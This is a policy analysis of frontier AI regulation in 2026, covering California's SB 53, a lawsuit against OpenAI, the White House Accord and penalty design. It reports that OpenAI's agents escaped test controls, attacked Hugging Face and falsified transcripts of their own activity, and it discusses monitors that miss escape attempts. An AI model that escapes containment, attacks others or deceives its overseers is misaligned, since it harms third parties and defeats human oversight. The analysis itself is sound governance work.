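| A catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No: the damage was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
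| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category comes closest, because the agents escaped the controls that isolated them and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. But OpenAI had to report this only if the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can judge that with confidence. A company that would rather not report can usually find a reason to think the increase was not material.

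The fourth category also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports more broadly that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The exclusion sensibly spares researchers from having to report misbehavior they provoked under controlled conditions, but that reason is weaker once the model has left the experiment and attacked another company.

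The main attacker, OpenAI's internal model, may not have been a "frontier model" under the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data do not show whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is the law's threshold. If it took fewer, the duty to report did not apply, however capable the model was. Capable models are likely to fall below the threshold more often as training methods become more efficient.

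OpenAI nevertheless disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The weakness of SB 53 therefore did not keep this attack secret, but disclosure would have depended much more on OpenAI's goodwill if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

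When KQED wrote about the attack that month, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had better containment, or they may have had similar failures and not disclosed them. Because no law required any of the companies to disclose such events, outsiders could not tell which was true, and the companies that were more open risked looking more dangerous.

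The injury requirement could also leave a more serious event unreported. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until it led to someone's death or injury, and by then the government might have been using the model for months.

Even a reportable incident may produce little information. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a developer only has to give the date of the incident, a brief description, the reason it counts as critical and whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, and the public receives only an annual summary of incidents. The quarterly summaries on internal use could reveal more, but they cover only the assessments a company chooses to carry out, so a company that examines its models less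 closely has less to submit.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He said he had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was not finished.

### How to widen the reporting duty

The Institute for Law & AI recommends seven amendments to SB 53, in this order of priority:

1. Make specified events reportable whether or not they cause harm. These would include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's evasion of its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously.
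2. Let Cal OES add further categories by regulation.
3. Apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general models, including those below the compute threshold and those still in training.
4. Add near misses and any other incident that the developer itself considers important for public safety, public health or national security.
5. Allow Cal OES to compel records and testimony and to examine the systems involved with outside experts. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years.
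6. Replace the summaries on internal use with quarterly reports on every type of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially.
7. Let Cal OES share reports with other governments and warn developers that have the same weakness.

The first change would do most to close the gap. Developers can usually establish as fact whether an agent escaped its test environment, but can only give an opinion on whether the escape materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reporting the escape would also take little work compared with running the tests that produced it, so a duty to report it would easily pass the proportionality test.

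Companies can report only the incidents they notice, though, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for them.

The duty to report whatever a developer considers important is harder to enforce because the state would have to prove what the company believed, although relying on the company's own opinion avoids legal uncertainty. A large developer could also have many near misses, and Cal OES would need staff who could pick out the serious ones. A form that separated completed attacks from minor escapes would help.

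### The attorney general's inquiry and lawsuit

California was able to act without an amendment. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, then sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

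The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also claims that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of not following its internal policies. That resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework, but the older laws allow him to challenge a much wider range of conduct because they do not require an incident to fit one of four categories.

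Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include better monitoring and secure test environments. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

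In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had worked openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour. Similar problems at other developers may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care, but they do not show that it was careful.

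The inquiry also shows how hard it is to get information after an incident. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power could not establish how many incidents had occurred or what caused them. That would support giving Cal OES its own power to investigate.

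General laws are a useful backstop because they apply even to problems that legislators did not foresee. But they mostly take effect after the damage is done, and a court may take years to decide whether an untested theory of public nuisance covers escaped AI agents, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models.

### From the company's standards to the state's

Newsom moved back towards parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. It asked how California could:

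- place independent assessors inside frontier companies to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that companies already produce;
- require a kill switch and check that it keeps working;
- extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cases such as the Hugging Face attack.

The resulting recommendations, published in November, went further than the order and together would abandon the principle behind SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more detail.

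| Question | SB 53 | The November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | Each developer | The state, referring to national and international standards |
| Must outsiders check the developer? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| How soon must a developer report a critical incident? | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Can the state shut a model down? | No | Yes, in an emergency |
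| Can the state limit the use of AI to design new AI? | No | Yes, with a cap |
| Which whistleblowers does the law protect? | Employees who work on the risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

The recommendations also deal with auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want more work. Under the proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that were not independent or competent. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of that pressure.

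A kill switch can stop a model running on computers the developer controls, but it can't recall a stolen copy or published weights. It also does little good if nobody notices the problem in time. In July, OpenAI could not have switched off the agents attacking Hugging Face because it did not know about the attack, so better monitoring may be more urgent than a kill switch.

The evidence for the recommendations is uneven. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports outside verification, and the Hugging Face attack supports wider and faster reporting. In both cases the state can point to a lighter rule that did not work well. The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input, depends more on forecasts. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks full self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027, but many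 experts expect slower progress. The recommendations also include a duty to disclose how much computing power a company devotes to automated AI research, and that duty would be easier to justify as a first step.

None of these recommendations was law in early December. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to carry out the plan after taking office in January.

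### What New York, Illinois and outside assessors add

Other state laws keep SB 53's basic design but are meant to correct some of its weaknesses. New York and Illinois have similar statutes for frontier developers, and California passed two more laws in 2026 to prepare a market for outside assessment.

| Law | What it adds | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a dedicated state oversight office | Whether the office will have enough expert staff |
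| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year | Whether a yearly audit can keep up with new models |
| California's SB 813 | A system for certifying organisations that assess the safety of AI models | Whether developers with poor safety practices will use it |
| California's AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity | Whether enough qualified auditors exist |

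The RAISE Act's main additions are a three-day deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline gives the state a better chance to warn other companies, but only about events that count as incidents. The office may matter more, because officials who read every company's framework can compare them and notice when one developer has an unusually weak plan. California's Cal OES deals mainly with wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies, so frontier AI is a small part of its work.

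Illinois makes the larger change because it no longer relies on companies to report on their own compliance. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor might see the internal tests that OpenAI's critics could not. Audits also make vague promises more awkward for companies, since an auditor can't easily confirm that a company kept them. But if the company's own framework remains the standard, an audit can show only that the company followed its plan, not that the plan was adequate. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release.

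SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal for licensed private regulators. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. Governor Newsom presents the law he signed as a framework for assessing safety and risk, not as protection from liability. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* calls it the first state system for certifying safety and risk assessors.

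Legal protection would greatly affect which developers volunteer. Without it, a developer can still show customers and insurers an independent opinion, and may cite a good assessment in court as evidence of care, but these benefits are greatest for companies that expect to do well. King and Lenox found that heavy polluters were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, which did not inspect its members. A scheme with serious inspections may instead deter the companies that most need them. Newsom's order sped up SB 813 and AB 1405, and the November recommendations would then make outside assessment compulsory.

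### One national rule or many state laws

Critics of state AI laws object that companies will face different requirements in different states. A developer releases much the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest rule everywhere and fill in several sets of forms. If states count training compute differently, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, one state's law could cover a model that another's does not.

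Congress has considered overriding these laws more than once. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued for a single national framework, but the Senate rejected the ban that July. Later that year, other lawmakers tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* announced a letter opposing the override from 36 attorneys general of both parties. The attorneys general welcomed federal efforts on AI but insisted on keeping their power to protect residents in the meantime. Congress left the override out of the bill.

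In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, thought in late 2026 that Congress was unlikely to override it soon and that a court challenge was the greater risk.

The objection that state laws create a patchwork of rules is fairly weak against SB 53 as it stands. The law applies to a handful of very large companies, and meeting three similar disclosure duties costs them little more than meeting one. SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, although no such federal rule exists yet. The experts who advised California in 2025 thought the state could align its standards with those elsewhere and still protect its residents.

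The objection becomes stronger if states start to set safety standards themselves, because a company can send the same incident report to three states but can't train one model under three incompatible limits. A federal law that set an adequate standard would then be better than several state ones. A federal override with no such standard would remove existing duties without replacing them, which is why the attorneys general opposed it.

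### How the state laws meet the six conditions

State laws cover large developers better than a voluntary code does, because none of them can opt out. But California's SB 53 misses well-funded newcomers with little revenue and capable models below the compute threshold. Each company also decides how specific its promises are. Independent checking is the weakest point until Illinois's audits begin or California requires outside assessment.

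A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty, though a vague framework makes this less likely. The threat of enforcement is credible because the statute is already in force and the attorney general has shown that he will sue under other laws too. California has also begun to learn from a failure that caused no deaths. The state ordered a review of the law two months after the Hugging Face attack, and the review produced recommendations two months later. That is fast for a government, but by early December the state had still not changed the reporting duty, which had not covered the attack.

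## The 2026 White House Accord and testing by agreement with governments

The federal government chose a lighter approach on 29 September 2026, eleven days after California's governor ordered a review of his state's AI law. President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies' signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president.

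The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some commentators use only the first half and others only the second, but both names refer to the same agreement. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not machines far cleverer than people. On the same day, the president told federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", so the accord covers the frontier models that companies already have.

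### What the six companies agreed

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
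2. An internal team, which makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

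Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, so the accord's external auditor is an improvement. The accord also deals with the kind of failure that had just occurred, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release.

An unusual strength of the list of signatories is that it includes Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice but accepted an external audit here. The list also has obvious gaps. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the EU's code and Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting. No Chinese or European developer took part. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the text purports to speak for companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training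 them. Far more companies deploy these models than train them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

### What the auditor can and cannot do

The accord is not legally binding. It sets no penalty, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification process, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It doesn't name the auditors or say what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor or testing method.

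This matters because the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company designs a monitoring system to review one in every hundred actions its agents take. If the auditor finds that it does so, the control is operating as intended, even if an agent could do great damage with the other 99. A good auditor would probably criticise the design anyway, but could not point to any standard that the company had failed to meet. A financial auditor is in a stronger position, because the company did not write the accounting rules.

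The accord also leaves open who sees the results and who can stop a release. An auditor might discover, a week before a launch, that a company's monitors miss most attempts by agents to escape. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem. But the accord sets no deadline for the fix and doesn't require the company to delay the launch in the meantime. If the directors let the launch go ahead, the accord doesn't entitle the auditor to publish the finding or warn the government. The auditor might have negotiated that right separately, as METR did with Anthropic.

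Directors who take the job seriously could still delay the launch, since a board has authority over the company's management. The government can also intervene in other ways, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. But that power does not come from the accord, and there is no published rule for when officials will use it.

### The deadlines set in December

The accord contained no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on several dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

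| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The accord's deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has complied, for example by hiring an auditor by the end of December. The order of the steps is less satisfactory, because companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. At their first meetings, the committees may therefore be able to confirm little more than that the company has a team and an auditor.

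Hiring the auditor early lets someone with outside experience comment on the standards before the company settles them. But an auditor who helps design a control may later be reluctant to report that it was badly designed.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The wording on the board meeting is weaker still, because a company can aim to hold a meeting without holding one.

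The task force, which President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, could at least embarrass companies that miss a deadline. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after 4 October, at the beginning of February 2027, just after the second set of deadlines. If the report listed which companies had taken each step, customers and investors could compare them. The president did not ask for such a list when he set up the task force.

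### The case for self-policing

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and gave two main reasons for leaving the companies to police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him as saying that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that developers had already done "tremendous self-policing". He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used the models for harm.

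National Law Review makes the first argument more carefully, giving the familiar reasons that developers know more than regulators and that detailed rules soon become obsolete. But the accord rests on the assumption that outsiders can understand a developer's controls well enough to audit them.

The president's reliance on law enforcement suits cases where a person misuses a model. It does much less about a model that causes harm without instructions, as in the Hugging Face attack, where there was no malicious user to arrest.

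Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". He may be right in the long run, because customers won't trust AI systems that attack other businesses, but a company that does extra testing can lose customers in the short run, as in the two-firm game. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the more modest claim that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

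The accord has some support outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says the accord is "in many ways a positive step" and offers a path towards a self-regulatory standard. He adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### The critics' case

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026, Axios) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks this can't work. He believes only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because developers make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences.

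Critics could also cite a New York Times report from the day of the signing. Based on company emails, it said OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, while its executives pressed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, employees saw the danger but could not get the company to act. The accord's internal team would help then only if it could delay a test or a launch. Companies promised to "empower" the team, but the accord doesn't specify its powers.

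Supporters can reply that a public promise carries some legal risk. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit might face a lawsuit or an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. But the offence would be the false claim, so a company that dropped the audit and said nothing would face less risk.

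### When competitors set standards together

The signatories' promise to meet and set standards creates a problem with antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts usually accept joint technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. They are much stricter about agreements to fix prices or limit production.

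If the six companies agreed on a common way of testing whether an agent can escape from a restricted environment, the agreement would probably be lawful, because each company could still release what it liked and customers could compare the results. An agreement not to release any new model before June would make customers wait for better products, and a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output even if the companies' motive was safety.

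The hardest cases lie in between. An agreement not to release any model until it passes the escape test is a safety standard, but it delays products. It could also keep out a small competitor if the test is expensive and large customers refuse to buy models that haven't passed it.

Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's meetings may raise antitrust concerns and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Even if those suits fail, they give each company's lawyers a reason to keep the joint standards modest. The president's signature doesn't remove the risk, because a voluntary agreement cannot suspend antitrust law.

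The standards most likely to lead to lawsuits are also the ones that would most improve safety. A rule that makes both developers wait would solve the problem in the two-firm game, but a common testing method alone would not.

A law would largely avoid this. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and a public agency can consider whether a standard would keep out newcomers. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, though it would need to stop companies from using the exemption to divide up the market.

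### The FRONTIER Act as the statutory alternative

Congress is considering such a law. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act contains many of the principles in the accord and in the state laws, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The choice between the accord and the bill is therefore mainly about whether the law should require these practices.

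A statute with the same requirements would cost the six signatories little more than the accord does if they keep their promise. It would also apply to companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and would prevent signatories from withdrawing when keeping the promise became expensive. The statute would cost the signatories much more if they break their promise, but it would also do much more good in that case.

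The bill's prospects are uncertain. President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that consensus was "elusive". Johnson also thought technical progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report obsolete. Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January 2027, which may make a bill easier to pass, but the president could veto it.

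There are other proposals besides the FRONTIER Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. In the same week, OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. On 4 December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for immediate legislation and a separate AI regulator.

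The accord leaves legislation open, saying only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An earlier, firmer promise to turn a voluntary code into law did not produce one. Liu describes how President Obama's administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012, when Obama said he would work with Congress to put its principles into law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but no member of Congress sponsored it. Industry called it an excessive obstacle to innovation, while advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

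Liu thinks that because the government buys a lot of AI, it has more influence over AI companies than it had over the companies that collected personal data. It could, for example, refuse to buy models from a developer that had no external auditor. That would give the accord a real penalty without a new statute. The requirement would work best on companies that want government contracts, and a later president could easily drop it.

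### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government also tests frontier models, if their developers agree, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration formed CAISI by restructuring the US AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to share models with. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

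Executive Order 14409, which the president issued on 1 June, turned such deals into a general scheme, the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. A developer can voluntarily submit an unreleased model for review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The drafters chose that limit because a longer review might slow American innovation. Officials assess the model's capabilities and risks, and the developer then decides what to do.

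The government can offer companies something useful in return. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published that June, lists resources that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer may not know which details about a pathogen are dangerous, whereas government scientists with access to secret research might. Even a developer that cares mainly about its own liability therefore has a good reason to volunteer.

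But a developer with worrying results may fear a leak or pressure to delay the release, so the government is least certain to receive the models it most needs to see. Even when officials receive a dangerous model, the order gives them no power to act on what they find.

Another weakness is that the review takes place shortly before a developer shares a model with others, so it would probably have missed the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face six weeks later.

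Liu reports that some in the industry considered the order a sensible first attempt, while critics called it toothless. Soon after its publication, several policy groups asked Congress to make the reviews compulsory. Congress could do this without a licensing system, by requiring developers to hand over their models for testing but letting them decide whether to release them. That would deal with reluctant developers and be much less burdensome than licensing.

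### How Britain gets access to models

Britain has relied on testing by agreement for longer. At the end of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. The summit's statement gave both governments and companies a role in external safety testing. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would do the government testing.

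Sunak admitted that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", as The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reports. He argued against introducing them at once because legislation takes time and the government needed to act faster. He also said that ministers had to know exactly what they were legislating for, and that the institute's tests would give them the evidence.

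This was a reasonable position for 2023, when few people outside the companies had examined the models. Its weakness is that the companies control much of the evidence. Three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had reportedly not provided it by the following April. If a government waits for test results before it legislates, companies that can decline testing can also delay legislation.

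No British law obliges developers to cooperate with the institute, so a developer can decide which version of a model to share, how long the testers may have it, and whether to switch off its safeguards to reveal its underlying capabilities. It can also refuse to share records of how a model behaved in training. If the testers find a serious flaw two days before a launch, they can urge the company to wait but can't order it to.

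Developers have reasons to cooperate. The institute has hired experts from the leading companies, so its tests may find faults that a developer would want to fix. A company that refused access would also have to explain itself to ministers and journalists. These reasons will probably persuade a developer that wants to be seen as careful, but are less likely to persuade one that is behind its competitors and about to release a model, or one based in a country where British opinion matters little.

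### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more voluntary texts appeared at the end of 2026. In November France led an international declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as supporters, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also lists Japan and Microsoft.

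On 4 December King Charles III hosted the launch of ten "Dumfries House Principles" at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting of about 60 people, many from technology companies, at a house in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential discussions afterwards and published the result.

| | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined | At least six governments and ten companies | Companies that helped to draft the principles, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |
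| Who stayed out | The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta | No government signed, and Meta and xAI are not among the companies named |
| What they promised | Some independent testing, early warnings of serious incidents, and shutting systems down when they go wrong | Safety, honesty and transparency "by design", testing before deployment, and human control of the gravest decisions |
| Who checks | Unclear | Nobody |

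The Paris call contains the more practical promises. Its supporters will work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models. This is difficult with existing safety reports because each company writes them in its own way. The early warnings could also help, because other companies may learn what to look for from an attack by one company's agents.

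The promise to shut systems down is harder to rely on, because the company that made a faulty system may also have to decide whether something has gone wrong. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the text, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader. Under them, developers and those who deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), and decisions to kill, to convict someone of a crime or to deny someone care should remain with people. Few executives would object to these principles in public, and an outsider could not easily show that a company had broken one.

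Accounts differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse cites the BBC and calls the companies "signatories". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) also cites the BBC but says that the companies agreed to the principles without formally signing them. It adds that royal sources saw the companies' help with drafting and presence at the palace as a sign of voluntary support. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which closely follows the foundation's announcement, does not mention signing, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the principles were "developed with" the companies. The companies most likely expressed support without signing anything.

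Signing would have made it harder for a company to claim later that it had never accepted one of the principles, but it would not have created a way to check or enforce compliance. The foundation said its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

### Britain's plan for a global agreement

Besides voluntary action, the Dumfries text calls for international agreement on "red lines" for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. The British government has a similar aim. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that humans had to stay in control of it. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a global agreement, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III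 and tech leaders unveil principles*.

Britain has good reason to act internationally, because it has few frontier developers and a model trained abroad can harm people in Britain. A common rule would also reduce each country's fear that its companies will fall behind. However, the G20 includes the United States and China, which did not join the Paris call, and President Trump opposes binding rules even at home. The National reports that ministers also speak of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which could go ahead without the United States and China but would then lack the two countries that lead in AI.

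Britain could act sooner on a smaller scale. Parliament could require any developer that offers a frontier model in Britain to give the AI Security Institute access before release. The companies that already cooperate would have little more to do, and the institute would no longer need the consent of the others. At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, would find such a law hard to avoid because its headquarters are in London.

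## How penalties can deter violators without disadvantaging compliant firms

Suppose a law requires two competing developers to test and secure their models, at a cost of $50 million each. One complies and the other does nothing. If the authorities never notice, the violator has $50 million more to spend on research or lower prices. A $1 million fine would still leave it $49 million ahead. The same advantage tempted each firm to break the code in the two-firm game, and a penalty removes it only if its size reflects what the violator gained.

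### How to calculate the gain

The British government commissioned a review of regulatory penalties in 2005 from Richard Macrory, a law professor. Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, covered 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities, and recommended six principles. A penalty should aim to:

1. change the offender's behaviour;
2. eliminate any financial gain from non-compliance;
3. suit the particular offender and the rule at issue;
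4. be proportionate to the offence and the harm;
5. restore the harm, where appropriate;
6. deter future non-compliance.

The principle of eliminating financial gain protects compliant firms. Macrory observed that some businesses work out how much they can save by breaking a rule, and expect a court to leave them with part of the saving. Brightmine's *Sanctioning change* quotes the earlier Hampton review, which found that court penalties in Britain often did fail to reflect the gain. Macrory therefore wanted regulators to be able to impose variable penalties with no upper limit, subject to appeal to an independent tribunal. He also proposed "profit orders" that would let a criminal court take away the profits of a breach on top of any fine.

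Macrory accepted that the gain can be hard to calculate, but pointed to regulators that had managed it, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1984 the EPA has used a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", to prepare settlements with polluters. A notice in the Federal Register (2005) describes three kinds of gain:

- Delayed costs. A factory that installs a filter two years late can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime.
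- Avoided costs. A factory without a filter never pays for the electricity and labour to run it during those years.
- Illegal competitive advantage. The violator makes sales that it could not have made lawfully, for example by selling the banned pesticide DDT.

The EPA's BEN model calculates how much a company gained by delaying or avoiding the costs of compliance. It compares what the company spent with what it would have spent by complying on time, adjusts for tax and inflation, and adds the return on the money up to the day the company pays the penalty. According to the EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, the user needs only a few facts, such as the cost of complying and the dates of the violation and of compliance.

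The same method would work for an AI developer. Suppose one complies two years late, and that it earns 10 per cent a year on money it does not spend on safety. Ignoring tax and inflation, its gain might look like this:

| Source of the gain | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 million security upgrade, two years late | 40 × 1.1² − 40 | $8.4 million |
| Monitoring costs of $10 million that it should have paid at the end of each year | 10 × 1.1 + 10 | $21.0 million |
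| Profit on extra sales from releasing a model before its tests were complete | An estimate from sales records | $20.6 million |
| Total gain from non-compliance (G) | | $50.0 million |

The sales figure is the easiest to dispute, because the developer can argue that customers would have chosen its model anyway. The EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* records that the agency treats such gains case by case, with no standard formula, and that after 21 years of using BEN it was still revising its approach on the advice of its scientific advisers. For frontier AI, these sales could be the largest part of the gain, since a lead of a few months may bring in customers who stay for years. If so, a regulator that counted only the saved safety costs would leave the violator with most of its advantage.

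The EPA also adds a "gravity" component, which reflects how serious the violation was. Repaying the gain only puts a violator back where it would have been if it had complied, and the gravity component leaves it worse off than the firms that did.

During the consultation on BEN, one commenter proposed limiting each penalty to the gain or the environmental damage, whichever was less. The EPA rejected this as unfair to firms that had "resisted the temptation to violate the law". It also thought the limit would invite violations wherever the gain exceeded the measurable damage. This reasoning applies even more strongly to frontier AI. A developer that skips testing whether its model can help with biological weapons will usually cause no harm, because most models and most users are not dangerous. A penalty based on actual damage would almost always be zero until a disaster happened.

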